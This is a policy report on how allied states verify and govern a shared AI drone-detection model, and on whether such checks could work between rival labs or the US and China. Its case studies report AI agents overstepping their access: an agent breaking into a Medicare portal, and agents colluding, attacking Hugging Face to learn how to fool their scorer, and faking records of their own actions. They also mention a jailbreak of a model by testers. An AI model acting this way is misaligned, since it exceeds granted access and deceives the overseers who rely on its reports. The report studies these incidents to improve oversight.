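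A suspended system can stay connected if it still helps the crew. If the old radar finds only 70% of drones, a model that has slipped to 80% is still worth having on the screen, but the crew should bring back the observers and stop treating an empty screen as a sign that the sky is clear. If the system's hash is unknown, the crew should disconnect it, because nobody can say what it is running.

### Caveats, and who answers for a mistake

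National caveats are limits that a government puts on what its forces may do in a coalition. In Afghanistan, several NATO members used them to keep most of their troops out of the south, where much of the heaviest fighting took place. Equipment can come with similar limits. The supplying state might lend the drone model on condition that it never directs fire, and the receiving state might require an operator to confirm every alert.

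Both limits are easy to respect at one airfield but harder on a shared network. A detection might pass from the airfield to a neighbour's command system and then to a third ally's interceptor, whose crew does not know about the supplier's condition. The limit therefore has to be attached to the data, for instance as an "alert only" label that the interceptor's software checks before accepting a target. Where two states' limits differ, the network should apply the stricter one.

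Under the international law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for what its own forces do. If the receiving state's crew shot at a paraglider because the model had classified it as a drone, the receiving state couldn't pass the responsibility to its supplier. The supplying state might share responsibility if it had knowingly helped with an unlawful act, but an unintentional flaw in a model would be unlikely to meet that test.

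The two governments can settle compensation separately between themselves. Under NATO's 1951 agreement on visiting forces, when a visiting force alone causes damage to third parties, its government pays 75% and the host pays 25%. A sealed system supplied without soldiers probably falls outside that formula, so the two states need their own clause. It would be reasonable for the receiving state to pay for damage caused by its own choices, such as the threshold and the operators' training, and for the supplying state to pay for damage caused by faults it knowingly hid or changes it made without notice.

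Investigators then settle most cases from the logs. Before the shot at the paraglider, someone at the airfield may have lowered the threshold to 0.5, the supplier may have installed a new version without announcing it, or the operator may have confirmed the alert within a second without looking. An investigator can distinguish these explanations only if the system recorded the settings, the software's hash and the time of each click.

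### Which updates need a new test

The acceptance names one configuration, as a NATO badge would, so it needs a rule for what happens when the supplier changes something.

| Change | What has to happen first |
|---|---|
| A new menu, a corrected manual or anything else that leaves detections untouched | Notice, and a new hash for the changed file |
| New weights, a new threshold, a new processor or new software for preparing the picture | Two weeks' notice, the full library of test clips and 40 live flights with no more than four misses |
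| A new task, type of target or place, a connection to a weapon, or learning that continues after delivery | A new acceptance with full trials |
| A drop on the test clips of more than two points overall, or five for any type of drone | A new acceptance with full trials |

Forty flights are too few to measure a small change in detection, but they will usually reveal a large one. A model that detects 95% of drones would pass about 95% of the time, and one that had fallen to 80% would fail about 92% of the time. The clips are better for finding small changes because both versions are tested on the same ones. Suppose that out of 1,000 clips, the new version finds 20 drones that the old one missed and misses 40 that the old one found, so detection has dropped by two percentage points. If the versions were equally good, a split this lopsided would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

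The state has to compare each update with the version it originally accepted. If it compared each update only with the previous one, a model that its supplier retrains every two months could lose one percentage point each time, pass every comparison, and fall from 95% to 89% within a year, below the 90% the state requires.

Two weeks is sometimes too long to wait. If a new kind of drone appears over the border on Monday, the supplier may have a model by Thursday that recognises it. The receiving state could run the new version on separate hardware alongside the accepted one. It would mark the new version's alerts as provisional and switch that version off after 14 days unless it had passed the usual checks. The accepted version would still cover the same threats as before, so the main risk is extra false alarms.

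The receiving state also needs the right to refuse an update and to go back to the previous version. In return, it has to accept that the supplier won't support old versions forever. It can fairly ask for support until the acceptance expires, with an exception for serious security flaws.

### Watching for misses that nobody sees

Operators see every false alarm, but they learn of a drone the model missed only if something else detects it. A month with no detections in the log may therefore mean that no drones came or that the model missed all of them.

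Check flights are the best way to measure how often the model misses drones, because the crew knows that a drone was there. Records from the radar and the guards help too. If the radar or the guards detected 50 drones over half a year and the model alerted on 44 of them, its detection rate for those drones was 88%. It may have done worse on drones that both the radar and the guards missed.

The state should also keep testing the operators, for example by showing them one recording of a gull per shift as a false alert. If they approve most of these alerts, the human approval specified in the acceptance is not an effective check, even if the model is working perfectly.

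Several users need to pool their logs to identify rare faults. A fault that appears once in 10,000 hours would occur about once a year at a single airfield, where the crew could easily dismiss it as a fluke. Ten airfields running the same model would record it about nine times a year between them. The supplying state is the natural one to collect these reports, but each report also reveals a gap in the defences of the state that files it. Monthly counts of misses and false alarms by type of drone and weather would be enough for most purposes, and the receiving state could release video case by case.

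### The breach at the Medicare portal

A supplier's discovery of a fault helps an ally only if the supplier tells the ally about it. A civilian case from 2026 shows how slowly this can happen, even when nobody disputes the facts.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it got into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information or patients' records.

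OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September they emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the message the following afternoon. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear until nine days after OpenAI sent the email. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had meant to finish investigating first, but should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The company apologised for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

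OpenAI took 54 days to record the breach and another 29 to tell the agency. The news took nine more days to reach the top of the Australian government. A duty to report within a day of discovery would have removed nearly all of the 29-day delay, but only better monitoring could have shortened the first 54 days. The recipient was responsible for the last nine.

An incident clause for the drone model should cover all of these delays:

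- What counts: harm, near misses, security breaches and unexplained behaviour, including events at another customer's site that involve the same version.
- When the clock starts: as soon as either state has good reason to suspect an incident, whether or not anyone has investigated it.
- How fast: a first notice within 24 hours, which can be four lines long, a fuller account within a week, and a final report after the investigation.
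- Who receives it: a duty officer who answers at any hour and acknowledges the message. Both sides ring the number every few months to check that it works.
- What to keep: the logs, the version and the settings from the incident, for at least a year. OpenAI could find the June breach in August because it still had records to review.
- Who else may know: the other allies on the same air defence network, with enough detail to act on.

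Early notices will often be wrong, and a supplier has some reason to fear that news of an unrepaired flaw will reach an enemy. The notification clause can limit who sees the details until a fix exists. It also has to avoid punishing early reports, because if every notice led to suspension, the supplier's engineers would have a motive to delay reporting until they were certain. It is better to make lateness itself grounds for suspension and not to treat a prompt notice as an admission of fault.

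### NATO's Maven and the missing kill switch

The receiving state can suspend the drone model at any time, but the supplier or its government may also be able to withdraw it. NATO faces the same uncertainty about one of its main systems.

Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors into one picture for commanders. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), NATO completed the purchase on 25 March 2025, six months after setting out what it needed. NATO bought the system without a competition. Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* reports that nine member nations were already using the software. In The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir’s War AI, NATO Says*, Admiral Pierre Vandier of NATO's transformation command describes Maven as an off-the-shelf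 choice for which Europe still has no viable alternative.

Concern about that dependence grew in October 2026, when Ukraine reported restrictions on Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's satellite internet service. Terminals stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which hampered Ukraine's interceptor drones. *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* (Gray, 2026) reports that American officials, Ukrainian officials and SpaceX's chief executive gave conflicting explanations. Some Ukrainians and Europeans suspected a political motive, because President Trump had just demanded that Ukraine stop hitting Russian refineries.

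Palantir's head for Britain and Europe, Louis Mosley, responded that Maven has no kill switch and that neither the company nor the US government can turn it off remotely. He also said customers can run it without Palantir staff. This is plausible for software that a customer has installed and controls. Starshield runs on satellites that SpaceX controls, so it is closer to a drone model that runs on the supplier's computers.

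An installed platform still needs updates, and it may contain another developer's model. NCIA lists large language models among Maven's applications without naming their makers. Anthropic began offering its models to the Pentagon through Palantir in 2024, according to Fortune (2026). An ally that gets a promise about the platform should ask for the same promise about every model inside it.

### When a supplier falls out with its own government

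Anthropic's position changed quickly. For a time it was the only AI vendor approved for classified American military work, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. Its open dispute with the Pentagon over Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance began in about January 2026, according to Fortune, and the two disagree about what started it. Anthropic became the first American company that the Pentagon labelled a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then signed classified deals with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. The company and the Pentagon were still in court in July, when Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) appeared. By then, Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping another American agency use one of its models.

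NSPM-11 now protects American forces against a vendor that withdraws a system, but an ally would have had no say with either side in this dispute. If the ally's component had contained an Anthropic model, the ally might have lost support for it because of a disagreement over American surveillance.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement applied worldwide and covered the company's own foreign employees. Officials were worried about a method of bypassing the models' safeguards to get help with hacking. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

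Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why this surprised lawyers. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. The June letter treated access to a model as an export. If the United States is the supplying state and runs the drone model on its own computers, partly to avoid exporting anything, it can no longer count on remote use being exempt. A lawyer quoted by SC Media UK adds that export controls on goods such as chips usually set out restrictions in advance, which gives customers time to plan.

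### Did allied governments lose access?

The order covered citizens of allied countries, and the worldwide shutdown cut off governments too. According to Chatham House, Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that British government researchers who had built Fable 5 into their work found their tools disabled without warning. Downing Street asked for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told a newspaper that there was "zero chance" of one.

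The order also cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, which was looking for the kind of flaw that worried Washington. Its testers had developed a way around Fable 5's safeguards within hours of getting access, then spent two more days extending it. The Stack's *Anthropic forced to switch off new models by abrupt export control* quotes Theo Bearman, a policy researcher, who pointed out that the institute couldn't help Anthropic fix such weaknesses while the ban lasted.

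On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards beforehand. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic was still arranging Mythos access for international partners. For some allied governments, the gap therefore probably lasted longer than the 18 days from 13 June to 1 July.

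No public report describes an allied weapon or command system failing because of the order. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the ban had direct implications for defence because the most capable models now help run drones and counter-drone systems, but he did not identify any system that had stopped working. Most users had had both models for only days. A cut-off after two years of use would probably do far more damage, because by then staff would have forgotten how to work without them.

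### Building at home

Supporters of European systems can point to two cases from a single year in which access to American technology became unreliable. The International Centre for Defence and Security wants European allies to have their own advanced models for coordinating operations across land, sea, air and other domains. The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives* reports that France is developing a platform called Arcadia with several suppliers and expects a usable version by mid-2027. The Netherlands wants a European alternative within two years, and Germany has left Palantir off its shortlist. Germany had already ruled out Maven in April, when the head of its cyber command said it was "inconceivable" that a company's employees could have access to the national military database.

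These systems will do less than Palantir's, at least at first. A person familiar with Germany's plans said the options would not match Palantir but should meet about 80% of the country's needs within a year. NATO's top commander says he has yet to find anything that combines such varied data as flexibly as Maven. *Palantir's clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026) reports that Palantir's chief executive, who has a commercial interest in the matter, calls European officials reckless for turning away from American technology.

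They will also cost a lot. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that in 2024 the Pentagon issued contracts worth more than $500 million to extend Maven from hundreds of users to thousands. By comparison, Britain's Sovereign AI Fund, meant to support home-grown developers in general, has £500 million.

Separate systems also make it harder for allies to fight together. If France, Germany and the Netherlands each use their own platform alongside NATO's Maven, engineers have six connections between the systems to test, and to retest after updates. CEPA, a Washington think tank, found that governments moving military data to the cloud often choose national firms, such as Thales in France and Leonardo in Italy, and that the resulting differences hinder intelligence sharing. It also found that the three AUKUS partners lacked a common accreditation standard for handling data, so their teams couldn't work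 on the same document.

A yearly average is a poor guide to choosing between foreign and domestic air defence systems, because an attack might come while the foreign one is unavailable. By a rough calculation, if the domestic system does 80% as much, the foreign one still does more over a year unless it is unavailable for more than 73 days, and the June order lasted about 18. A supplier's government may also be most tempted to restrict a system when it disagrees with an ally about how to fight, as Ukrainian officials suspected over Starshield.

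How a state should prepare to lose access to a partner's system depends on the component. Few European states could soon build a rival to the best American language models, so a state that uses one for planning should make sure its staff can still plan without it. A drone detector is a much smaller model, and many allies could build a modest one themselves. The receiving state could use its partner's detector for as long as it is available and keep a cheaper one of its own in reserve, even if the reserve detector finds only 80% of drones.

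The receiving state should also check that the sealed box would keep working after a dispute with its partner. Engineers can cut every outside connection for a month and set the box's clock forward by a year. If detections stop because a licence has expired, the licence acts as a kill switch, which the supplier may not have known about.

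## What carries over to AI laboratories and to rival states

The receiving state got its evidence about the drone model from an ally with the same enemies, compatible secrecy rules and good reason to stay on friendly terms. Competing AI laboratories also want to know how safe each other's models are, as do the United States and China, but these rivals lack some or all of those advantages. A method that works well between allies may therefore fail between rivals.

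### What each method relies on

| What it relies on | Methods allies use | Between competing laboratories | Between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared secrecy law | Exchanging raw test records and failure logs, borrowing a partner's factory inspectors | Partly, if both can enforce a contract in the same courts | No |
| Repeated dealings | Accepting findings or certificates, reporting incidents early | Partly | Early reports at most |
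| Power to punish | Suspending a component, refusing updates, claiming compensation | Only if customers, courts or a government do the punishing | Only through retaliation |
| On-site access | Visits, joint trials, taking randomly chosen boxes apart | Yes, through an outside evaluator | Possibly, after long negotiation |
| Mathematics alone | Hashes, zero-knowledge proofs | Yes | Yes, for models that both sides know about |

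A supplier can give an ally a list of the conditions in which its drone model fails, because an official who leaked the list could go to prison. Two American laboratories can get some of the same protection from a confidentiality contract. The threat of prison would not protect an American list shared with China, because passing it to the Chinese military would be part of a Chinese official's job.

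Repeated dealings keep allies honest because a supplier tempted to hide a fault expects to meet the same partner at next year's exercise. AI laboratories also deal with each other repeatedly, through shared customers and evaluators. The United States and China have dealt with each other for decades, but either could gain more from a single deception just before a war than from all their later cooperation.

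Rival states can allow each other on-site access, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when their inspectors visited each other's missile bases under arms control treaties. But inspecting an AI system carries a risk that counting warheads doesn't, because an inspector who manages to copy a model's weights leaves with the model itself.

A hash comparison gives the same result whoever runs it. Attestation, a chip's signed statement about the software it is running, is less neutral because both sides have to trust the chip's maker. In July 2025, China's internet regulator questioned the American company Nvidia about possible back doors in one of its chips. Nvidia denied there were any, but the regulator would be unlikely to accept attestation from an American chip about an American model.

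### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results at the same time. OpenAI (2025) tested two Claude models through the public interface open to any paying developer, and Anthropic tested four OpenAI models. Each company relaxed some safeguards on its own models that would have interfered with the tests.

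OpenAI found that the Claude models were slightly better than its own best model, o3, at following a developer's instructions when a user challenged them. They were worse than o3 and the smaller o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. In tests of whether models make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made up more. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any of the models. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely than o3 to help with misuse, including giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

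Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. For one test, OpenAI's staff had found the prompts by attacking particular models, then reused them unchanged on Claude. Claude scored well partly because nobody had searched for prompts that work on it. A receiving state would make the same mistake if it tested an ally's drone model only on clips that had fooled its own model. In one jailbreak test, Claude seemed to do worse than o3 until OpenAI allowed for errors by the automatic grader. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions, and eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* quotes Anthropic's researchers as calling the science of such tests "new and far from mature".

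The exercise needed little trust because neither company exposed much that a customer couldn't already see. That also limited its value, since the tests covered models already on sale, and OpenAI had released the newer GPT-5 by the time the results came out. Among the degrees of recognition that allies use, the exercise counts as information sharing, because OpenAI doesn't report that either company accepted the other's results in place of its own.

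Each model ran on its developer's computers, so in theory the developer could have given its competitor a more cautious version. There is no sign that either developer did, and because the models were public, a suspicious tester could repeat some of the prompts from an ordinary customer's account and compare the answers. The state receiving the drone model cannot make this check, because that model has no ordinary customers.

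### Three institutes, one model, three scores

National AI institutes have tested models together since 2024, and their results show how much honest testers' measurements can differ. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports on tests of Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. On school-level maths problems, Singapore measured a score of 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%.

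The three teams then shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on how long the model could reason. Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after the correction.

Scores on a reading test ranged from 73.3 to 82.7, and this time a bug was not the cause. The American team had let the model reason step by step and had spent longer refining its instructions, so it measured something closer to the model's best performance. The other teams measured how the model performs with basic instructions. A buyer might want either figure but needs to know which one it has.

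Testing agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, is harder. In July 2025, nine members of the institutes' network ran a larger exercise, described in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Two AI models judged whether agents had behaved safely. They disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time, and in most languages they were more lenient than the reviewers. In the cybersecurity tests, faults in the test machines affected 13 to 40% of the tasks that agents failed. If an agent failed 50 of 100 tasks and faults affected 40% of those failures, its true success rate could be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

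Rivals would find it hard to resolve differences as the institutes did, because that involved experts from friendly governments meeting every week and opening their code and logs to each other. If American and Chinese testers got results 6.5 points apart, each side might suspect the other of cheating, and neither would want to show the logs that could explain the gap. They would have to agree on details such as the length limit and the rule for extracting answers before anyone ran a test. The institutes suggested registering experiments in advance for similar reasons. A downloadable model would be a good first choice for rivals to test, since neither would depend on the other to supply it.

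### METR's six days at OpenAI

A company may let a neutral outsider see things it would never show a competitor. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let in two people from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that a mistake had made impossible. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could fool it. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents also faked part of the record of their own actions, always on a small scale.

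The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, spoke at some length with nine of its researchers, and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. This was far more access than Anthropic and OpenAI gave each other in 2025. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

OpenAI still limited what the investigators could examine and publish. It chose the dates they investigated, and the parties agreed on seven questions, which didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The company could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the arrangement. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where the report notes otherwise. OpenAI had also locked away the unreleased model behind most of the attack, so the investigators couldn't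 run it.

METR used random sampling, a good way to check whether it had the full record. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and supplied a broader set after METR pointed out that these were incomplete. METR then picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript each one came from. It concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. A receiving state could check the drone model's records the same way, by picking 100 take-offs at random from the range's radar log and looking for each one in the supplier's test report.

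The transcripts were so long that METR used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, which weakened the analysis because copies of the same model made up about 5% of the attackers. METR found that the model made errors and described malicious behaviour too charitably, and couldn't rule out that it had lied.

METR also depends on companies to invite it back. It acknowledges that this influenced some judgement calls during drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes, and wanted the law to require it if companies won't agree. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent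 root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation.

Even a questionnaire can be useful when both sides expect to deal with each other again. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident in its tests of GPT-5. METR couldn't verify everything on such a list, but a company that expects to work with the same evaluator on its next model has something to lose by lying.

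### Six companies and their auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that each company promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

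In early December the companies agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

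The auditors may therefore arrive a month before there are standards to audit against. Each company also chooses its own auditor and sets its own standards. Under NATO's agreement on quality inspections, by contrast, the buyer writes the requirements and the supplier's government provides the inspector. The accord would be much stronger if the six companies adopted a common standard and an outside body decided who was qualified to audit them.

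Under the voluntary accord on AI standards, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so competitors see the reports only if the company publishes them. This contradicts Trump's statement to reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", quoted in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

The promised controls cover a real problem. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as wanting to ensure that models don't access computer systems "in unexpected ways", which describes the Hugging Face break-in well. If a receiving state's planning tool contains one of these companies' models, the state could require access to the auditor's report as a condition of the contract. A company that refused would lose the sale, a penalty the accord lacks.

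Demand for outside evaluators goes beyond the United States. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) describes a discussion whose participants generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators besides the national institutes. It also describes China's ambition to build its own institutions for governing AI. If those institutions develop separate test methods, American and Chinese scores will be even harder to compare.

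### Twenty-two practices for testing military AI

American, Chinese, Indian and European experts have agreed on a list of practices for how states should test military AI, though it binds no government. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) explains that they finished the list in December 2024, after nearly two years of unofficial ("track 2") talks.

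The full text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, has 22 practices, lettered A to V. Several match what the receiving state wanted to know about the drone model:

- Practice A requires test data from conditions as close as possible to those of real use. It accepts some synthetic data, because militaries can't always film enemy targets.
- Practice D calls for new tests before every move to a different operational environment. A model certified in the desert would need testing again before it went to a fjord.
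- Practice H treats the operators' ability to supervise the system as part of the test, and keeps targeting decisions with human commanders and operators.
- Practice K covers the whole system as well as its parts, including how it works with older equipment on a network.
- Practice N asks for special care with models that keep learning in use, because they can drift into states that nobody has tested.

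It is encouraging that Chinese and American experts could agree on this much. Practice D is stricter than many certificates, and practice H deals directly with human control, which NATO's principles address only with the word "appropriate".

But the wording is weaker where a state would have to show something to others. Several practices on design and deployment say what testers "must" do, but the word doesn't appear in the seven practices on standards, incidents and confidence-building (P to V). Practice T suggests that states publish aspects of how they test, including their criteria for rigor, where national security allows. It doesn't ask them to publish results. No practice gives one state a right to test another's system.

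Practice S comes closest to outside scrutiny. Under it, governments should consider standards for investigating "high consequence incidents" with military AI, including who may see secret information about the system. It does not specify whether an investigation should go beyond the country where the incident happened. METR's terms at OpenAI could serve as a first draft of such standards, with agreed questions, a limited period, named data and a right to redact. A government would probably insist on tighter limits than OpenAI did.

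Under Practice V, states should follow the precautionary principle of "caution, pause, and review" until they have more experience. That is hard to reconcile with the American memorandum of June 2026, which ordered agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Experts can agree on caution in an unofficial meeting, but their governments worry about what the other side will deploy in the meantime.

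### Washington and Beijing talk about AI

American and Chinese officials held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They met for a new AI dialogue in September 2026, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. After President Xi visited Washington that month, both governments announced that they would continue the talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

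An incident channel is a sensible first step between rivals because neither side has to reveal how its systems work. If a software fault sent a Chinese naval drone into American waters, a quick message from China could keep an American commander from treating it as an attack. The commander could wait ten minutes before firing even without fully believing the message.

The announcements don't define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the breach of its Medicare portal, and a better telephone number would have done little to shorten that delay. A rival also has reasons to misuse the channel, for example by blaming a deliberate probe on a faulty model. Each side would therefore want evidence with the message, such as a log that its author had hashed and handed over before the dispute began. The hash would prove that nobody had changed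 the log since then, but not that the log was accurate.

### Proving that something does not exist

Proposals for AI treaties go much further than a hotline. Scientists from China and Western countries issued IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which calls for independent audits and for research on how to verify claims about AI safety. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, cites nuclear treaties as models and would have states prevent anyone from creating an AI far more capable than humans.

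An inspector under such a treaty has to find out whether a forbidden model exists anywhere in a large country. The receiving state, by contrast, already had a particular drone model and wanted to know how well it worked and whether it was the tested version. A hash can't reveal a hidden model, because it can only identify one that the owner has declared.

Random inspections have the same gap. Suppose a state declares 200 data centres, inspectors visit 20 of them each year, and a banned project is running in one. The inspectors have a 10% chance of visiting that data centre in any year and a 41% chance over five years. If the project is in an undeclared data centre, the chance is zero.

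Many proposals therefore start with the chips. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of them, and 100,000 chips that draw about a kilowatt each need about 100 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes use. A site that size is hard to hide from satellites. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips used for large training runs should occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights. The developer would keep records of the run, and inspectors could repeat small parts of it to check that the training described in the records produced those snapshots. They would also track who owned the chips, so that nobody could stockpile them in secret.

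This might work for the largest models but would miss most of the components that allies exchange today. A drone recogniser with 100 million weights can be trained on a few ordinary graphics cards, which together draw less power than two kettles, so satellites will not detect the training. For small military models, rivals may have to settle for rules on a weapon's observable behaviour, such as keeping armed drones a set distance from each other's ships.

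### Rehearsal, or a luxury of friendship?

Some checks between allies could serve as rehearsals for checks between rivals. Britain and Norway practised nuclear inspections on each other, which let them find the practical problems without a diplomatic crisis each time. Allies could do the same with sealed test boxes, hash checks at start-up and inspections of randomly chosen hardware. A procedure that causes disputes even between allied test teams is unlikely to work between the United States and China.

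Starting early would also help. Britain and Norway were still working on their information barrier after eight years. The START treaty of 1991 took nine years of intermittent negotiation, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. AI developers release new models every few months, so negotiators who started from nothing would be designing checks for technology that had already changed.

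The argument against this is that allied checks work only because allies can tolerate being wrong about each other. Suppose a check catches 90% of swapped models and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. An ally supplies 1,000 components, and installers have put the wrong model in ten of them by mistake. The check catches nine and lets one through, so about one accepted component in 940 is wrong. Now suppose a rival declares 1,000 components and has deliberately swapped 300. The same check lets 30 through, so about one accepted component in 23 is wrong. A rival will also choose the swaps that the check is worst at catching, so the real share of wrong components would be higher.

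The consequences also differ between allies and rivals. If an ally's drone model performs worse than promised, the receiving state still has its radar, and both governments want to fix the problem. A rival that hides a banned weapon does so to gain an advantage, and the other side may not find out until the weapon is used.

This objection is strong against copying the allied agreements themselves, because memorandums on test data, recognised certificates and voluntary incident reports all depend on a partner that mostly wants to be honest. The objection is weaker against hashes, proofs and inspections, which don't depend on the other side's goodwill. But allied trials won't show how well these methods catch cheating unless someone in them tries to cheat.

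Allies can test their inspections in a joint exercise. The supplying state could give a team a month and a budget to put altered models into five of 20 drone-detection boxes, without telling the inspectors which ones or how many. The inspectors would then report which boxes they would reject. If they found only two of the five, both governments would learn how the other three got through, using only a month and the team's budget.
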